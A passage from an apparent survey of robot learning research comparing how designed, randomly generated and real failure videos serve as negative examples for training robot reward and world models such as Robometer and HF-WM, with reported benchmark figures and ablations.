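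The other score comes from a vision-language model that answers eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether an object floats without support. Failing at the task does not lower this score if the failure looks physically possible.

Tu and colleagues ran this training with and without the disturbances. They estimated the robot's actions from each generated video and compared them with the commanded actions. On failed runs, the error was 0.376 before this stage of training, 0.374 after training without disturbances and 0.336 after training with them. On successful runs, it was 0.328 after training with or without disturbances. This comparison is better evidence for designed disturbances than the DenseReward or FailureGen results, because the two versions apparently differed only in the disturbances. It does not show whether random noise would have worked as well.

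The gain in robot control was small. For each decision in 90 simulated household tasks, a policy proposed four short movements, HF-WM predicted their results and Robometer picked the best. Success rose from 27.8 to 30.0 per cent, equivalent to two more tasks out of 90. HF-WM did better as a substitute for real tests. Its predicted success rates for six policies had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates and differed from them by 2.4 percentage points on average. Neither test included a version of HF-WM trained without disturbances.

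### Robometer's mixture of negatives

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained their reward model on about a million videos from 21 kinds of robot and from people. In a successful video, the progress label rises steadily from 0 to 1. Failed runs are harder to label because progress may rise and fall several times, so Robometer learns from them by comparison. The worse side of a pair can be

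- a failed or weaker run of the same task
- a good run of a different task from the one in the instruction
- a successful video that the program has played partly or wholly backwards.

The network takes both videos in a pair as input and predicts which is better. Each video has eight frames, so the network can't use length to tell them apart. Replacing this joint comparison with the usual ranking loss, which scores each video separately, lowered agreement with the true order of unseen runs from 0.64 to 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1.

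Robometer uses many designed failures, so it is not entirely an alternative to them. Its collections that mix good and bad runs contain about 140,000 videos, half of them from *FailSafe* (2025), which introduces errors at particular stages of simulated tasks. About 38,000 of the videos show real robots, and 1,473 show simulated failures that Liang and colleagues made by adding Gaussian noise to every action.

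The failure-detection test used 100 runs by a real arm in unfamiliar scenes. Of these, 70 had failed, half through drops, spills and other irreversible errors and half through lack of progress. Robometer had an average F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. F1 combines the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its findings that are right. Here it probably measures how well a model recognises successes, because VLAC, which called too many runs failures, scored zero on five of the seven tasks. If F1 measured the detection of failures, calling every run a failure would have scored about 0.82.

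Liang and colleagues also removed one kind of negative at a time.

| Negatives in training | Agreement with the true order | Final reward, successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 0.643 | 0.320 |
| No failed or weaker runs | 0.585 | 0.235 |
| No runs of other tasks | 0.560 | 0.260 |
| No reversed videos | 0.480 | 0.150 |

Reversed videos are the easiest of the three to make, since they need neither a robot nor a simulator, but removing them hurt performance the most. They show progress being lost more directly than most other examples do.

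Optimising a policy against a learned reward can produce more failures of a kind that the reward model was trained on. Robometer's training data included runs of the wrong task, but *CriticHack* (2026) reports that policies optimised against it on a drawer task produced more wrong-object failures. The increase was 9.2 percentage points larger than with the ground-truth reward. Success also rose, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

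### Designed, random and real failures compared

None of these studies compares equal amounts of designed failures, random noise and real failures, so none shows which source makes the best negative examples. Fang and colleagues removed all failures at once, Santhosh and colleagues added generated failures to real ones, and Liang and colleagues removed sources without replacing them. Xu and colleagues came closest, comparing equal numbers of designed and real failures, but they did not include random noise.

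One experiment by Liang and colleagues measured what random noise adds. They trained a small version of Robometer on 1,709 successful simulated demonstrations, then added 1,929 failures made with Gaussian noise. On unseen tasks, agreement with the true order rose from 0.74 to 0.92, and the difference in final reward between successes and failures rose from 0.22 to 0.46. Policies trained on the resulting reward also learned two tasks faster. This is a strong result for such a simple method, but the failures in the ranking test came from the same kind of noise, so the figures may overstate how well the model would recognise other failures.

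### Failures that nobody listed

Designed failures can resemble real ones in their mix of types. *Guardian* (2025) reports that researchers ran a policy on 92 simulated tasks and labelled three of its failures on each by hand. The mix of failure types was similar to that in their designed data, although the individual failures may still differ. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) notes that recordings in which a person controls the robot can cover many chosen types of failure, while a policy running by itself produces fewer types but more realistic failures.

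The more serious limit is that a list of failures made in advance leaves some out. DenseReward's simulated failures don't include spilling contents or carefully grasping the wrong object. FailureGen can put a dropped reel into many scenes, but only if it first has a recording of a similar failure. Its main test could not reveal this weakness because Santhosh and colleagues excluded a recording in which the robot dropped a reel during transport, a failure outside their categories.

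Robometer draws on a much wider range of failures, but Liang and colleagues warn that it may still miss rare or subtle ones. It also cannot detect a weak grip until the object starts to slip. Tian and colleagues recommend combining designed failures with real ones, and using each failure of a robot in service to improve the simulator that generates the next set of designed failures. This would require companies and laboratories to keep the recordings of failed attempts that they now throw away.
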